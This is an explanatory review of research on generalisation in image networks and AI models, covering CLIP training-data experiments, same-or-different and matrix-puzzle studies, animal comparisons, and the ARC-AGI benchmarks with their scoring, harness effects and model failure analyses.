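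To test whether similar training pictures explained CLIP's success, researchers removed them and trained it again. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every web picture that was more similar than that, removing about 8 million of 200 million pictures in all. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2 to 44.8 per cent, while an ImageNet network that does equally well on ordinary photographs would be expected to score about 14. The same kind of deletion for ObjectNet barely changed accuracy, which went from 44.0 to 43.7 per cent. These closer matches therefore explain only a little of CLIP's advantage.

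This procedure left many other drawings in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimated that at least 11 million renditions remained, meaning drawings, paintings and similar pictures. They trained a classifier to tell photographs from renditions, used it to assemble 57 million photographs, and trained CLIP on those alone. For comparison they trained it on two other sets of the same size:

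| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs with 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training pictures as with 57 million, so more photographs alone would probably not prevent it. After the 2023 experiment had ruled out copying, this one largely ruled out the idea that CLIP had learned from photographs alone to recognize a drawing of a dog.

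A sketch was clearly out of distribution for a network trained on ImageNet, because only about 1 per cent of that dataset is renditions. When a model is trained on data from across the web, nobody can be sure that even the style of a test picture is new to it. Retraining on a filtered collection avoids this problem, but outsiders can't do that for a model whose training data are secret. The filter also has to separate photographs from renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this mainly by texture, so a highly detailed computer rendering could count as a photograph.

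### Familiar parts in new combinations

The results of the two deletion experiments are consistent if CLIP can combine a style with an object after training on examples of each separately. After the first deletion, the training data still contained photographs of dogs and sketches of other things. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility directly. They trained small versions of CLIP on photographs plus controlled amounts of clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles, then tested each version on sketches of the same group of categories.

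| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Four other styles | 30.1% |
| Sketches of some other categories | 19.2% |
| Four other styles and sketches of some other categories | 28.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of things that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| Four other styles and sketches that included the tested categories | 44.3% |

Variety in the training images helped a good deal, even when none of them were sketches. Surprisingly, adding sketches of some other categories slightly lowered the score. Kempf and colleagues suspect that the model learns a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows a cat or a car, the model treats being a sketch as evidence for "cat" or "car", and gives one of those answers when shown a sketch of a dog. When they instead used sketches of things that weren't among the possible answers, the drop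 disappeared and accuracy rose to 36.9 per cent. That supports their explanation, although the replacement sketches came from a different collection, which may also have affected the result.

CLIP correctly classified 50.7 per cent of doodles in categories whose doodles it had trained on, but only 1.7 per cent in the others. The captions may have contributed, because half of them named the style, which might have led the model to treat doodles separately from other styles. When Kempf and colleagues removed the style names, the model's final lists of numbers for doodles matched those for other styles more closely, but accuracy in the categories whose doodles it had not trained on was still only 0.7 per cent.

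So they compared the steps that lead to those final numbers. For each category in each style, they estimated how much every neuron (a single unit of the network) contributed to the answer, kept the most important ones, and traced which earlier neurons influenced these most. This gave them a diagram of connected neurons, called a circuit, for each combination, such as "dog as doodle" or "dog as painting". On a measure of circuit similarity, doodles scored 0.218 against other styles, while the other styles scored 0.268. Doodle circuits also shared fewer neurons with those of other styles. Kempf and colleagues conclude that CLIP generalises when it processes different styles through shared circuits. Their measurements are consistent with that, but the difference in similarity is small. The evidence is also only correlational, since nobody forced the circuits to merge and then checked whether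 accuracy rose.

Results for pairs of objects are more favourable. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested how well CLIP matches pictures with captions. They selected test cases whose objects had each appeared in the training data, but never all in the same example. CLIP found the right picture for a caption about as often for these new combinations as for familiar ones, but it was slightly worse on the new combinations when finding the right caption for a picture.

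They then tried to predict success from how often each object occurred in training, using the geometric mean. For two objects with frequencies f₁ and f₂, this is

√(f₁ · f₂)

Suppose dogs appear in a million training pictures and accordions in 100. The geometric mean is 10,000. Adding 100 pictures of accordions would raise it by 41 per cent, as would adding a million pictures of dogs. Adding pictures of the rarer object is therefore the most efficient way to raise the mean. Across models trained on anything from 3 million to 400 million pictures, success rose steadily with this mean until the best models came close to a perfect score. The relationship was statistically significant in every case, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not allow anyone to forecast a particular answer with confidence.

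The result is limited in two ways. Wiedemer and colleagues counted an object as present in a training photograph only if the caption named it and an image-tagging program found it. A photograph of a dog beside an accordion, captioned "my dog", would not count as showing the two together, so some of the pairs treated as new may have appeared in training. The task also tests an easy kind of combination. A search engine could pass by finding pictures of dogs and keeping those with accordions, without representing any relation between the two. Wiedemer and colleagues doubt that harder cases, such as keeping track of which of several objects is red, would be as predictable.

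### Monkeys, people and networks

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared people, monkeys, CLIP and older image networks in *A battery of image classification challenges reveals shared and distinct object categorization*. Of these, only people and CLIP had learned from language. They trained three macaques on more than ten sorting rules, over about 315,000 trials. On each trial, a monkey dragged a picture to one of two boxes and received juice if it chose the right one. The monkeys had to work out the rules from these rewards.

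The monkeys learned to separate animate from inanimate things with about 90 per cent accuracy within four to six days. In a larger version, they trained on 100 pictures, then sorted thousands of new ones. They sorted 75 to 93 per cent correctly under this rule and two similar ones, and did about as well on kinds of object missing from the training pictures as on familiar kinds. When the experimenters assigned kinds of object to the boxes at random, the monkeys learned more slowly and did poorly on new pictures of the same kinds. Storing examples can't fully explain this pattern.

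The monkeys did poorly on two rules that depend on human knowledge. One separated objects to do with fire from objects to do with water, and the other separated Western from Eastern objects, such as Easter eggs from mooncakes. The monkeys scored 46 to 64 per cent on the first rule and 50 per cent, which is chance, on the second. Networks trained on images alone did little better, scoring 53 to 75 per cent on the first and 46 to 60 per cent on the second. CLIP beat chance on both, and people were almost perfect.

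Zhang and colleagues then combined the results for every test picture in every task. The monkeys' pattern of successes and failures most resembled that of image-only networks such as AlexNet, while people's pattern most resembled that of CLIP and SigLIP2, a newer model that also learned to match pictures with text.

The comparison doesn't show that language caused the difference. CLIP and SigLIP2 also trained on far more pictures, and more varied ones, than the ImageNet networks. People made so few mistakes that any model with high scores would tend to resemble them. The monkeys grew up in a laboratory, with little exposure to objects such as mooncakes. In *Visual Categorization*, a commentary on the study, Wang suggests that monkeys with richer experience might learn the cultural rules too.

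People also do worse on altered pictures. They lost about a quarter of their accuracy on Burgert's photographs when these were divided into 36 pieces, and TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019) notes that even some ObjectNet pictures can confuse people. In Zhang's study, outline drawings slowed people down more than silhouettes did, and outlines were also harder for monkeys and networks. A drop in a network's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret until people have taken the same test.

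People bring a lifetime of visual experience even to unfamiliar photographs. Thalmann and Schulz (2025) point out that this makes it hard to separate generalisation from experience in people, just as large training collections do in machines. Psychologists try to avoid this problem by using artificial objects that nobody has seen before, and people make systematic mistakes on them. In one experiment that Thalmann and Schulz describe, people and rats learned to sort patterns into two categories, and the right answer depended on weighing two features together. Both species learned the training patterns equally well. On new patterns, the rats did about as well as before, but people's accuracy dropped substantially, apparently because they had looked for a simple rule where there wasn't one.

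## Experiments with visual relations: same or different, and matrix puzzles

No particular colour or outline predicts whether two shapes are the same, because the answer is "same" for two identical blue triangles and also for two identical red circles. Photographs of dogs, by contrast, contain many features that go with the word "dog", such as fur, grass and a lead. Matthew Ricci, who tested networks on sameness in 2018, told Quanta Magazine (2021) that it is the simplest question one can ask about a picture that has nothing to do with the picture's features. Researchers can also draw the shapes at random, so that neither people nor networks have seen them before.

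### Same or different, from 2011 to 2022

*Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test* (Fleuret, Li and colleagues, 2011) introduced 23 problems, the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT). In each problem, a rule sorts pictures of random closed curves into two categories. In problem 1, the two shapes are either identical or different. In problem 9, the largest of three shapes either lies between the other two or doesn't. Twenty people tried all the problems, seeing one picture at a time and finding out after each answer whether it was right. They counted as having learned a rule once they got seven pictures in a row right. They did this in 397 of 460 attempts, after about six pictures on average.

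Fleuret and colleagues gave the same problems to standard learning programs of the time, which were not neural networks. With 10,000 training pictures per problem, the better program got its error below 10 per cent on only 11 of the 23 problems. When it was trained on about as few pictures as people needed, it did no better than chance.

Even some of its successes were doubtful. In problem 8, a small shape lies either inside a large one or outside it. Fleuret and colleagues drew the shapes at random and tried to equalise the number of black pixels in the two categories, but the black pixels were still more spread out when the small shape lay outside. A program that measures only this spread is wrong 9 per cent of the time, although it does not represent "inside" at all.

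Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, trained nine convolutional networks on each problem, with a million pictures per problem. The networks learned many of the problems about position well but did worse on every problem about sameness. The hardest was problem 20, in which one shape is the mirror image of the other. Ricci and colleagues report that the best network was barely above chance on it after a million examples, while people learned it from about six.

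The SVRT problems also differ in the number and size of their shapes, so Kim and colleagues designed a fairer comparison. They made pictures that each contained two small square patterns of random pixels, and used the same pictures for two tasks. In one, the network had to classify the patterns as identical or different, and in the other, as side by side or one above the other. It learned the position task almost immediately in every run. Its success on the sameness task depended on the size of the picture, and when pictures were more than 60 pixels wide, more than half of the training runs never rose above chance, even after 20 million pictures.

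Larger patterns did not cause the same difficulty. A pattern 3 pixels wide can take 512 forms and one 7 pixels wide about 560 trillion, so a network that memorised individual patterns should have struggled with the larger ones. The networks struggled instead when the patterns could be placed in more positions. The number of possible displacements from one pattern to the other grows about 44-fold between the smallest pictures, 30 pixels wide, and the largest, 180 pixels wide. These results fit the idea that the networks learned subtraction filters and needed a separate one for each arrangement.

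Kim and colleagues then split each picture into two, with one pattern in each. They fed these to two copies of the network and combined the results at the end. This version easily learned to recognize sameness at every picture size, which showed that the network could compare two objects if they were already separated. Kim and colleagues concluded that networks probably need feedback mechanisms, such as attention and working memory, to separate objects themselves.

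That conclusion was too strong. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, argued that feedback might not be necessary. According to *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning*, deeper convolutional networks in the ResNet family later exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on problem 1, while the shallower AlexNet stayed at chance.

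Those scores were for shapes like those the networks had trained on. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) recounts that accuracy fell sharply when Puebla and Bowers tested such networks in 2022 on shapes that looked different from the training shapes. Separating the objects by hand helped only partly this time. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* reports a similar result for an AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet. After further training on pairs made from 20 shapes, the network was right on 82.2 per cent of new pictures of those shapes, but near chance on pictures of other shapes. People learned the relation from a few examples and applied it fully to new shapes.

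### What pretraining changed

Tartaglini and colleagues found a network that did much better. They used squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured shapes with textures, and photographs of objects, and they trained each network on one kind of object and tested it on all four. They compared two designs, the convolutional ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and can compare any two patches from its first layer, whereas a convolutional network brings distant regions together only in its later layers. The networks started from random weights, weights already trained on ImageNet, or CLIP's weights.

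Networks of both designs that started from random weights stayed at chance on squiggles, as in the earlier studies. Each figure in the table is the median accuracy, in per cent, over five training runs of a vision transformer that started from CLIP.

| Trained on | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
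| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

Networks trained on squiggles, the plainest objects, learned a relation that carried over to every other kind of object, while those trained on photographs learned one that was useless for squiggles. The likely reason is that two different coloured shapes in this collection always differ in colour, texture and outline together, so a network can get every answer right by comparing only colour and texture. Tartaglini and colleagues checked this with pairs that matched in only some of these respects. The transformer trained on coloured shapes labelled 89 per cent of pairs "same" when they shared colour and texture but had different outlines. After training on the same shapes in plain grey, it made this mistake on 2 per cent. So a network can learn a relation that holds for objects outside its training data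 but is not the intended one.

The starting weights mattered as much as the squiggles. Before CLIP had any training on the task, a simple classifier using its features could tell same from different with 80 to 100 per cent accuracy, depending on the kind of object. Training on squiggles may therefore have brought out a comparison that CLIP could already largely make. It is unclear why CLIP's original training helped, but the size and variety of its picture collection may have mattered, or captions with phrases such as "two of" or "same". The network's design mattered too, since a ResNet-50 that started from CLIP's weights and trained on squiggles averaged only 83.9 per cent on the other three kinds of object.

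All the "same" pairs were identical pixel for pixel, so matching small patches could have been enough. To test this, Tartaglini and colleagues made 1,024 realistic pictures of pairs of solid objects on a table. Each object was turned at random, so two copies of it differed in their pixels because of the angle and the light. The CLIP transformers were right on 80 to 90 per cent of these pictures without further training, and no other combination of design and starting weights did well consistently. This is good evidence that they compared objects, and later analysis of the inner workings of such transformers supports this. But the same training method doesn't always produce the same rule. One of the five runs on squiggles did much worse on the other kinds of object, although only the random seed was different.

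Puebla and Bowers (2024), in *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, objected that the CLIP transformer had not been tested on four of their 13 sets of new shapes, and that these four were among the hardest. They trained it and six other networks on SVRT shapes and tested them on all 13 sets, which included filled-in shapes and outlines with a gap. Most of the networks had components designed to pick out objects. They also added harder tasks from research on animals, including the source-pair puzzle, which requires matching pairs by their relation. The object-based networks did better than ResNet-50 on the simpler tasks but still struggled with the harder tasks and shapes.

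Other designs have since made progress. *Mind the Gap* (Kolner, Ortner and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that looks at small regions one at a time and records where each was. It generalised better to the 13 sets than earlier models did. The 2025 study of convolutional networks reports that they can learn the relation by meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small tasks to become good at learning new ones. The old claim that such networks cannot learn sameness no longer holds. It is harder to establish whether any of them has a rule that works for every shape, because there are always more shapes to test.

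### Matrix puzzles

Sameness is a single relation, and the network is told in training that this is the one that matters. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known intelligence test, asks the solver to discover the relation as well. It shows a grid of three rows and three columns with the last panel missing. Here is a small example in words:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| one square | two squares | three squares |
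| two circles | three circles | four circles |
| three triangles | four triangles | ? |

Along each row the shape stays constant and the number rises by one, so the answer is five triangles. No cell in the grid shows five triangles, so the solver must infer the answer from the two rules. A puzzle may also vary the size or shading at random, so the solver must work out that these attributes don't matter.

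Researchers have generated large collections of such puzzles by computer. Barrett and colleagues introduced one of them, PGM, in 2018, with tests that keep chosen rules or combinations out of training. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* sums up this line of work as showing that many networks reach high accuracy on the rules they trained on but struggle with unseen ones. It also criticises PGM's test of unseen rules, because a puzzle can combine an unseen rule with a familiar one. In the example above, a network that had trained on "the number rises by one" but not on "constant shape" could look for five objects of any shape, and it would be right whenever only one of the possible answers had five.

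RAVEN, another collection, had a worse flaw. Each puzzle offers eight answers, and each wrong answer differs from the right one in a single attribute. If the right answer is five large white triangles, the wrong ones might include four large white triangles, five small white triangles and five large white circles. Most of the answers show five objects, most show triangles, and most are large and white. A solver can therefore find the right answer without looking at the grid, by picking the most common value of each attribute. A network trained on the answers alone could score well, so a high score on the original RAVEN is weak evidence of reasoning.

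The geometry study avoids both problems. It offers only two answers, so there is no majority to find, and each row follows exactly one rule. The network turns each row into a list of numbers and chooses the answer row whose list is closer to the sample row's. With five of the 40 rules held out, all four networks beat chance. The Scattering Compositional Learner, which applies the same relation-finding module to every attribute, did best.

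Twenty-five people recruited online got 27.0 per cent of a set of these puzzles wrong, and the Scattering Compositional Learner got 26.8 per cent of the same set wrong. People also took longer on the kinds of puzzle that the network got wrong more often. These results don't show the familiar contrast between people who generalise easily and networks that don't. But the comparison slightly favours the network, because it had trained on 35 related rules and the people had trained on none.

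The study also offers an account of when a network will succeed. All the rows that follow one rule form a cloud of points in the network's internal space. For two unseen rules, the error depends on a signal-to-noise ratio, which rises with the distance between the centres of the two clouds and falls if the clouds spread out towards each other:

error = H(signal-to-noise ratio)

H is the share of a bell curve that lies more than a given number of standard deviations above the mean. A ratio of 0 means an error rate of 50 per cent, a ratio of 1 about 16 per cent, and a ratio of 2 about 2 per cent. The predicted error rates closely matched the measured ones in all four networks.

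Networks that learned a rule well did not always transfer it well. Among the rules they had trained on, all four networks recognised arithmetic ones (for example, the third panel has as many objects as the first two combined) more accurately than logical ones, such as "OR". But three of the four did worse on unseen arithmetic rules than on unseen logical ones.

### Rules and the statistics they leave behind

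A rule leaves statistical traces in the pictures it produces. Symmetrical patterns, for instance, have typical numbers of matching neighbours. A network could learn these traces and do well on new puzzles without learning the rule. In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to distinguish learning the rule from learning its traces.

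The experiment used a game on a grid of 49 covered tiles. The player uncovers tiles one at a time and tries to find all the red ones while hitting as few blue ones as possible. One of eight rules determines where the red tiles lie. For example, they may form a rectangle, a symmetrical pattern, or a shape and its copy. A player who knows the rule can infer where the remaining red tiles are.

For each rule, Kumar and colleagues also made boards that matched the statistics of the rule-made boards without following the rule. They trained a small network to predict any tile from the other 48. Starting from a randomly coloured board, they covered one tile at a time and recoloured it according to the network's prediction, passing over the whole board 20 times. With two exceptions, the finished boards did not differ significantly from the rule-made ones in the number of red tiles or in how often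 neighbouring tiles matched.

Eight hundred people played, each on one type of board. The learning programs, or agents, trained on two million games of one type and then played new boards of that type. People did better on the rule-made boards than on the matched ones, while the agents did better on the matched boards. People beat the agents on the rule-made boards for seven of the eight rules, and the agents beat people on the matched boards in seven of the eight cases. Three other network designs, including a transformer, also did better on the matched boards overall.

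Individual moves support the same conclusion. In one half-finished symmetrical game, the agent tended to choose a tile that symmetry guaranteed to be blue, while most people chose one that had to be red. Some agents trained only on rule-made boards also did better on matched boards, which they had never seen, than on new boards made by the same rule. They had evidently learned something closer to the statistics of the rule-made boards than to the rule.

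There were exceptions on both sides. The main agent did better on rule-made boards when the rule was a rectangle or a cross, and people gained nothing when the rule was symmetry. The design may also have favoured people on the rule-made boards and the agents on the matched ones. People already knew what a rectangle is, and a neural network had produced the matched boards, so other neural networks may learn their regularities easily. Kumar and colleagues mention both possibilities. They also suggest that training on large collections of data might produce a different result, since their agents were small and trained only on this game. The success of the CLIP transformers on sameness makes that more plausible.

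### Vision-language models and the difference between seeing and reasoning

Vision-language models accept pictures along with text and answer in words. They were trained on far more material than any of the networks above and don't need retraining for each puzzle. *Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 800 multiple-choice questions in eight tasks, and 30 people on a sample of these. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the three closed models in five of the tasks, and the average over all eight.

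| Task | Chance | People | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a visual rule | 16 | 68 | 28 | 21 | 29 |
| Matching nested patterns | 25 | 88 | 27 | 22 | 20 |
| Rotating an object mentally | 25 | 81 | 33 | 25 | 36 |
| Paper folding | 25 | 80 | 29 | 26 | 31 |
| Putting shapes together mentally | 25 | 82 | 35 | 43 | 52 |
| Average of all eight | 23 | 81 | 28 | 24 | 33 |

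These scores are close to what guessing would produce, but the vision-language models in the table date from 2024 and 2025. The best models of late 2026 are far stronger, so the table is a poor basis for judging current ones.

A model may answer such a puzzle wrongly because it misread the picture, or because it read the picture correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. Sinha and colleagues favour the second explanation. They measured how much of a model's attention (the weight it gives to each part of its input) went to the region of the right answer. Accuracy was higher when more attention went there, but even on the questions where this attention was highest, models were much less accurate than people. The researchers conclude that models can locate the relevant region but cannot reason reliably about what it contains.

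Their own figures leave room for doubt. When the model answered correctly, the attention score was 0.24 for the right option and 0.16 for the wrong ones. When it answered incorrectly, the scores were 0.18 and 0.17, so it had barely distinguished the right option from the others. Attention to a region also doesn't show that the model has registered the shape in it correctly.

Sinha and colleagues also found that people did worse as the questions got harder while the models' accuracy stayed flat, and they infer that the models lack the basic operations. But a model near chance on the easy questions has little room to do worse on the harder ones, whether it struggles with seeing or with reasoning.

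A more direct test is to give a model the same puzzle as a picture and as text that lists what the picture contains, as researchers have done with ConceptARC's grid puzzles. If the model solves the text version but not the picture version, it can do the reasoning, and its failure comes from reading the picture. Kim and colleagues did something similar in 2018 when they separated the two patterns by hand.

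## Experiments with rules learned from a few examples: the ARC tests

ConceptARC is a simplified offshoot of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of grid puzzles that Chollet published in 2019 alongside *On the Measure of Intelligence*. *On the Measure of Intelligence* argues that intelligence is efficiency in learning new skills, not skill at any particular task. Skill at a game such as Go may come from practice alone, so a test of intelligence has to limit how much the test-taker can practise. Each ARC puzzle has its own rule, and the solver sees only a few examples of it. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only things Chollet thinks almost everyone knows, such as that objects hold together and that one thing can be inside another.

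### A small puzzle, from demonstrations to answer

Each puzzle has a few demonstrations, which show a grid of coloured cells before and after a rule changes it, and a test grid to which the solver must apply the same rule. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours. The much smaller puzzle below, modelled on one in ConceptARC, uses grids with a single row.

| | Before | After |
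|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | blue, red, green | red |
| Demonstration 2 | yellow, yellow, orange, yellow, yellow | orange |
| Test | green, green, green, pink, orange, orange, orange | ? |

"Keep the second cell" fits the first demonstration but wrongly gives yellow in the second. "Keep the colour that occurs only once" fits the second but doesn't single out a colour in the first, where all three occur once. "Keep the middle cell" fits both, so the answer is a single pink cell. The answer counts only if the whole grid is right, including its size.

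The demonstrations don't prove this rule, because "keep the middle cell, except in rows of seven" fits them equally well, as in Goodman's riddle. The puzzles work as a test because their designers assume that a solver will prefer the simpler rule.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The original collection is now called ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the tests, describes its history. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5 per cent with a network that continued training during the test on each puzzle's demonstrations. Late that year a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent on another hidden set at low effort and 88 per cent at high effort. o3 was one of the first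 reasoning models, which are language models that write out many intermediate steps before answering. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores by model, has included models at 98.5 per cent since June 2026.

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but the rules involve several steps, or symbols whose meaning the solver must infer. People spend about 300 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 30 on the older ones. More than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles, and the foundation kept only those that people could solve. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's competition, the best entry solved 24 per cent of the private puzzles, at $0.20 each. The foundation announced the next year's results on 4 December 2026, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) summarises them. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 per cent, and three other teams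 passed 85 per cent. Competition entries run offline on limited hardware. Large commercial models don't have that restriction, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2, had a score of 95.8 per cent in November.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model might do well on such puzzles without being good at learning new rules. A developer has a model invent puzzles in the ARC style, solve them and check the answers automatically. The model then trains on the reasoning that led to right answers, and the cycle repeats. After millions of puzzles, most private ones would resemble something in the training data. The foundation calls this knowledge-dependent overfitting and believes it has happened with both collections, whether or not developers intended it.

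The foundation's evidence is a remark in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model had received grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or of which number stood for which colour, yet it referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, which is ARC's own code. Its training data must have contained ARC material. This doesn't show that the material accounts for its score, since the code is public and a model could learn it from a web page. But if the foundation is right, a private puzzle now gives these models a new case from a familiar distribution, or at most a new combination of familiar operations, rather than a new rule. Solving it therefore shows a lower step on the ladder of generalisation.

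### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 short video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The designers avoided letters, digits, conventions such as green for "go", and anything close to an existing game. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished it at the first attempt.

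The foundation published only 25 of the games to make overfitting harder. The other 110 are more difficult and share few mechanics with the public ones.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level, let h be the number that a typical successful person took on a first attempt (roughly the median of those who finished the level), and a the number that the model took. Then

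level score = (h / a)²

If the person needed 10 actions and the model 20, the model gets 25 per cent for the level. If it needed 100, it gets 1 per cent. A cap limits the reward for beating people, so that one lucky exploit cannot dominate the result. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. Suppose a model plays a game of five levels. It matches the person on levels 1 and 3, takes twice as long on level 2 and gets stuck on level 4. Its score is

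(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / 15 = 30 per cent.

Because of the squaring, a model that finished every level of every game but took three times as many actions as people would score only 11 per cent. A low score can therefore result from slow learning as well as from no learning. The score counts only moves in the game, and a model may reason for any length of time between them, so it measures how much experience the model needed, not how much computation it used.

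### One model, two harnesses

The best model scored 0.5 per cent when the games came out, and eight months later one scored 100 per cent. The table shows scores on private games through 2026. Its last two columns differ only in the harness, the software around the model that controls what it can remember and which tools it can use.

| Month | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
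| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

(ARC Prize also lists 97.7 per cent for Fable 5.2, without marking the harness.)

The standard harness discards the model's hidden reasoning after each move and carries forward only the notes in its visible reply. The provider adapter keeps that reasoning from move to move and condenses the older parts when the record gets too long. OpenAI had complained about the difference in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 solved all six levels of one game with these two functions switched on, while no leading model on the foundation's leaderboard had got past the first level.

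The figures of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent come from different effort settings. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the scores with both at the maximum setting are 62.7 per cent in the standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the adapter. Effort hardly affects the adapter scores, which stay between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent even when the reasoning setting is "none", whereas the standard scores range from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent.

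The adapter adds only the model's own earlier thinking and no information about the games. People in the foundation's tests could also remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, so in that respect the adapter gives the fairer comparison. The foundation defends the standard harness because every model then works through the same interface, and because a generally intelligent system ought to be able to write down whatever it will need later. Writing down what it will need is a real ability, but it is different from working out the rules of a game. The adapter results make it hard to maintain that GPT-6 Astra could not work out the rules. The standard results are a warning to anyone who builds a product on such a model, since a change in the surrounding software can lower its score by more than a third.

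Some harnesses contain help with the games. Before the launch, researchers built harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another game. The foundation concludes that such gains reflect the engineers' intelligence as much as the model's. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened and plan with it. Their 99 per cent is for the public games, which are easier. When a game went badly, they also reran it with another model and kept the better score.

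Developers could still have trained their models on many imitation games, and the foundation worries about this too. OpenAI's score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in two months under the same standard harness, which could be due to either a more capable model or targeted practice. The differences between public and private games make practice less useful, but nobody has measured by how much.

### How the models fail and how they succeed

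ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 recorded runs by two models that scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. The foundation's staff wrote down a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

In the most common failure, a model identified what an action did but drew no conclusion from it. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. Opus 4.7 had observed both actions by its sixth move but never put them together. Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for Breakout and wasted its moves testing that idea.

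Perhaps the most telling case is a level that Opus 4.7 won in 37 actions using the false theory that a click teleported its character. The next level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on targets until the run ended. Anyone who saw only the level it won would have concluded that it understood the game. Opus tended to settle quickly on a false theory, while GPT-5.5 often produced the right idea and then switched to others.

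Some of these may not have been failures to find a rule. GPT-5.5 did not reveal its reasoning by default, so the staff analysed separate runs in which it described what it was doing. It may have played differently in those runs than in the scored ones, which used the standard harness. The paint game is also the one that GPT-5.6 completed once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning. GPT-5.6 is a stronger model, which may partly explain its success, but an earlier model may sometimes have found the right idea and lost it a move later.

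GPT-6 Astra was much better at keeping track of the game. In the standard harness, it invented a shorthand for its notes. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", listed in order the changes to make to two mechanisms, which it named by their colour numbers. Other notes recorded where the controls were, what the player was carrying and which way it faced. With the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines, but it now finds that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the mechanics.

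It is not efficient in every sense. That run cost $17,332, or about $315 a game if it covered each of the 55 games in the semi-private set once. The foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted.

When Astra could also run code, it wrote software for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find paths, then one for fights and one for moving patrols. It used another program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen.

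Entrants in the 2026 competition worked in a similar way with smaller, open models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a Qwen model that runs without internet access. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents, each a session of the model that can write and run code, separately write programs that turn the "before" grids into the "after" grids. Another agent then inspects the solutions and revises the answers. For ARC-AGI-3, the system tests guesses about the rules by making a few moves, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files. The test games do not change its weights. On the competition's public leaderboards, the system scored 87.22 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Tufa Labs, which won the ARC-AGI-3 competition, scored 72.56 per cent on the private games.

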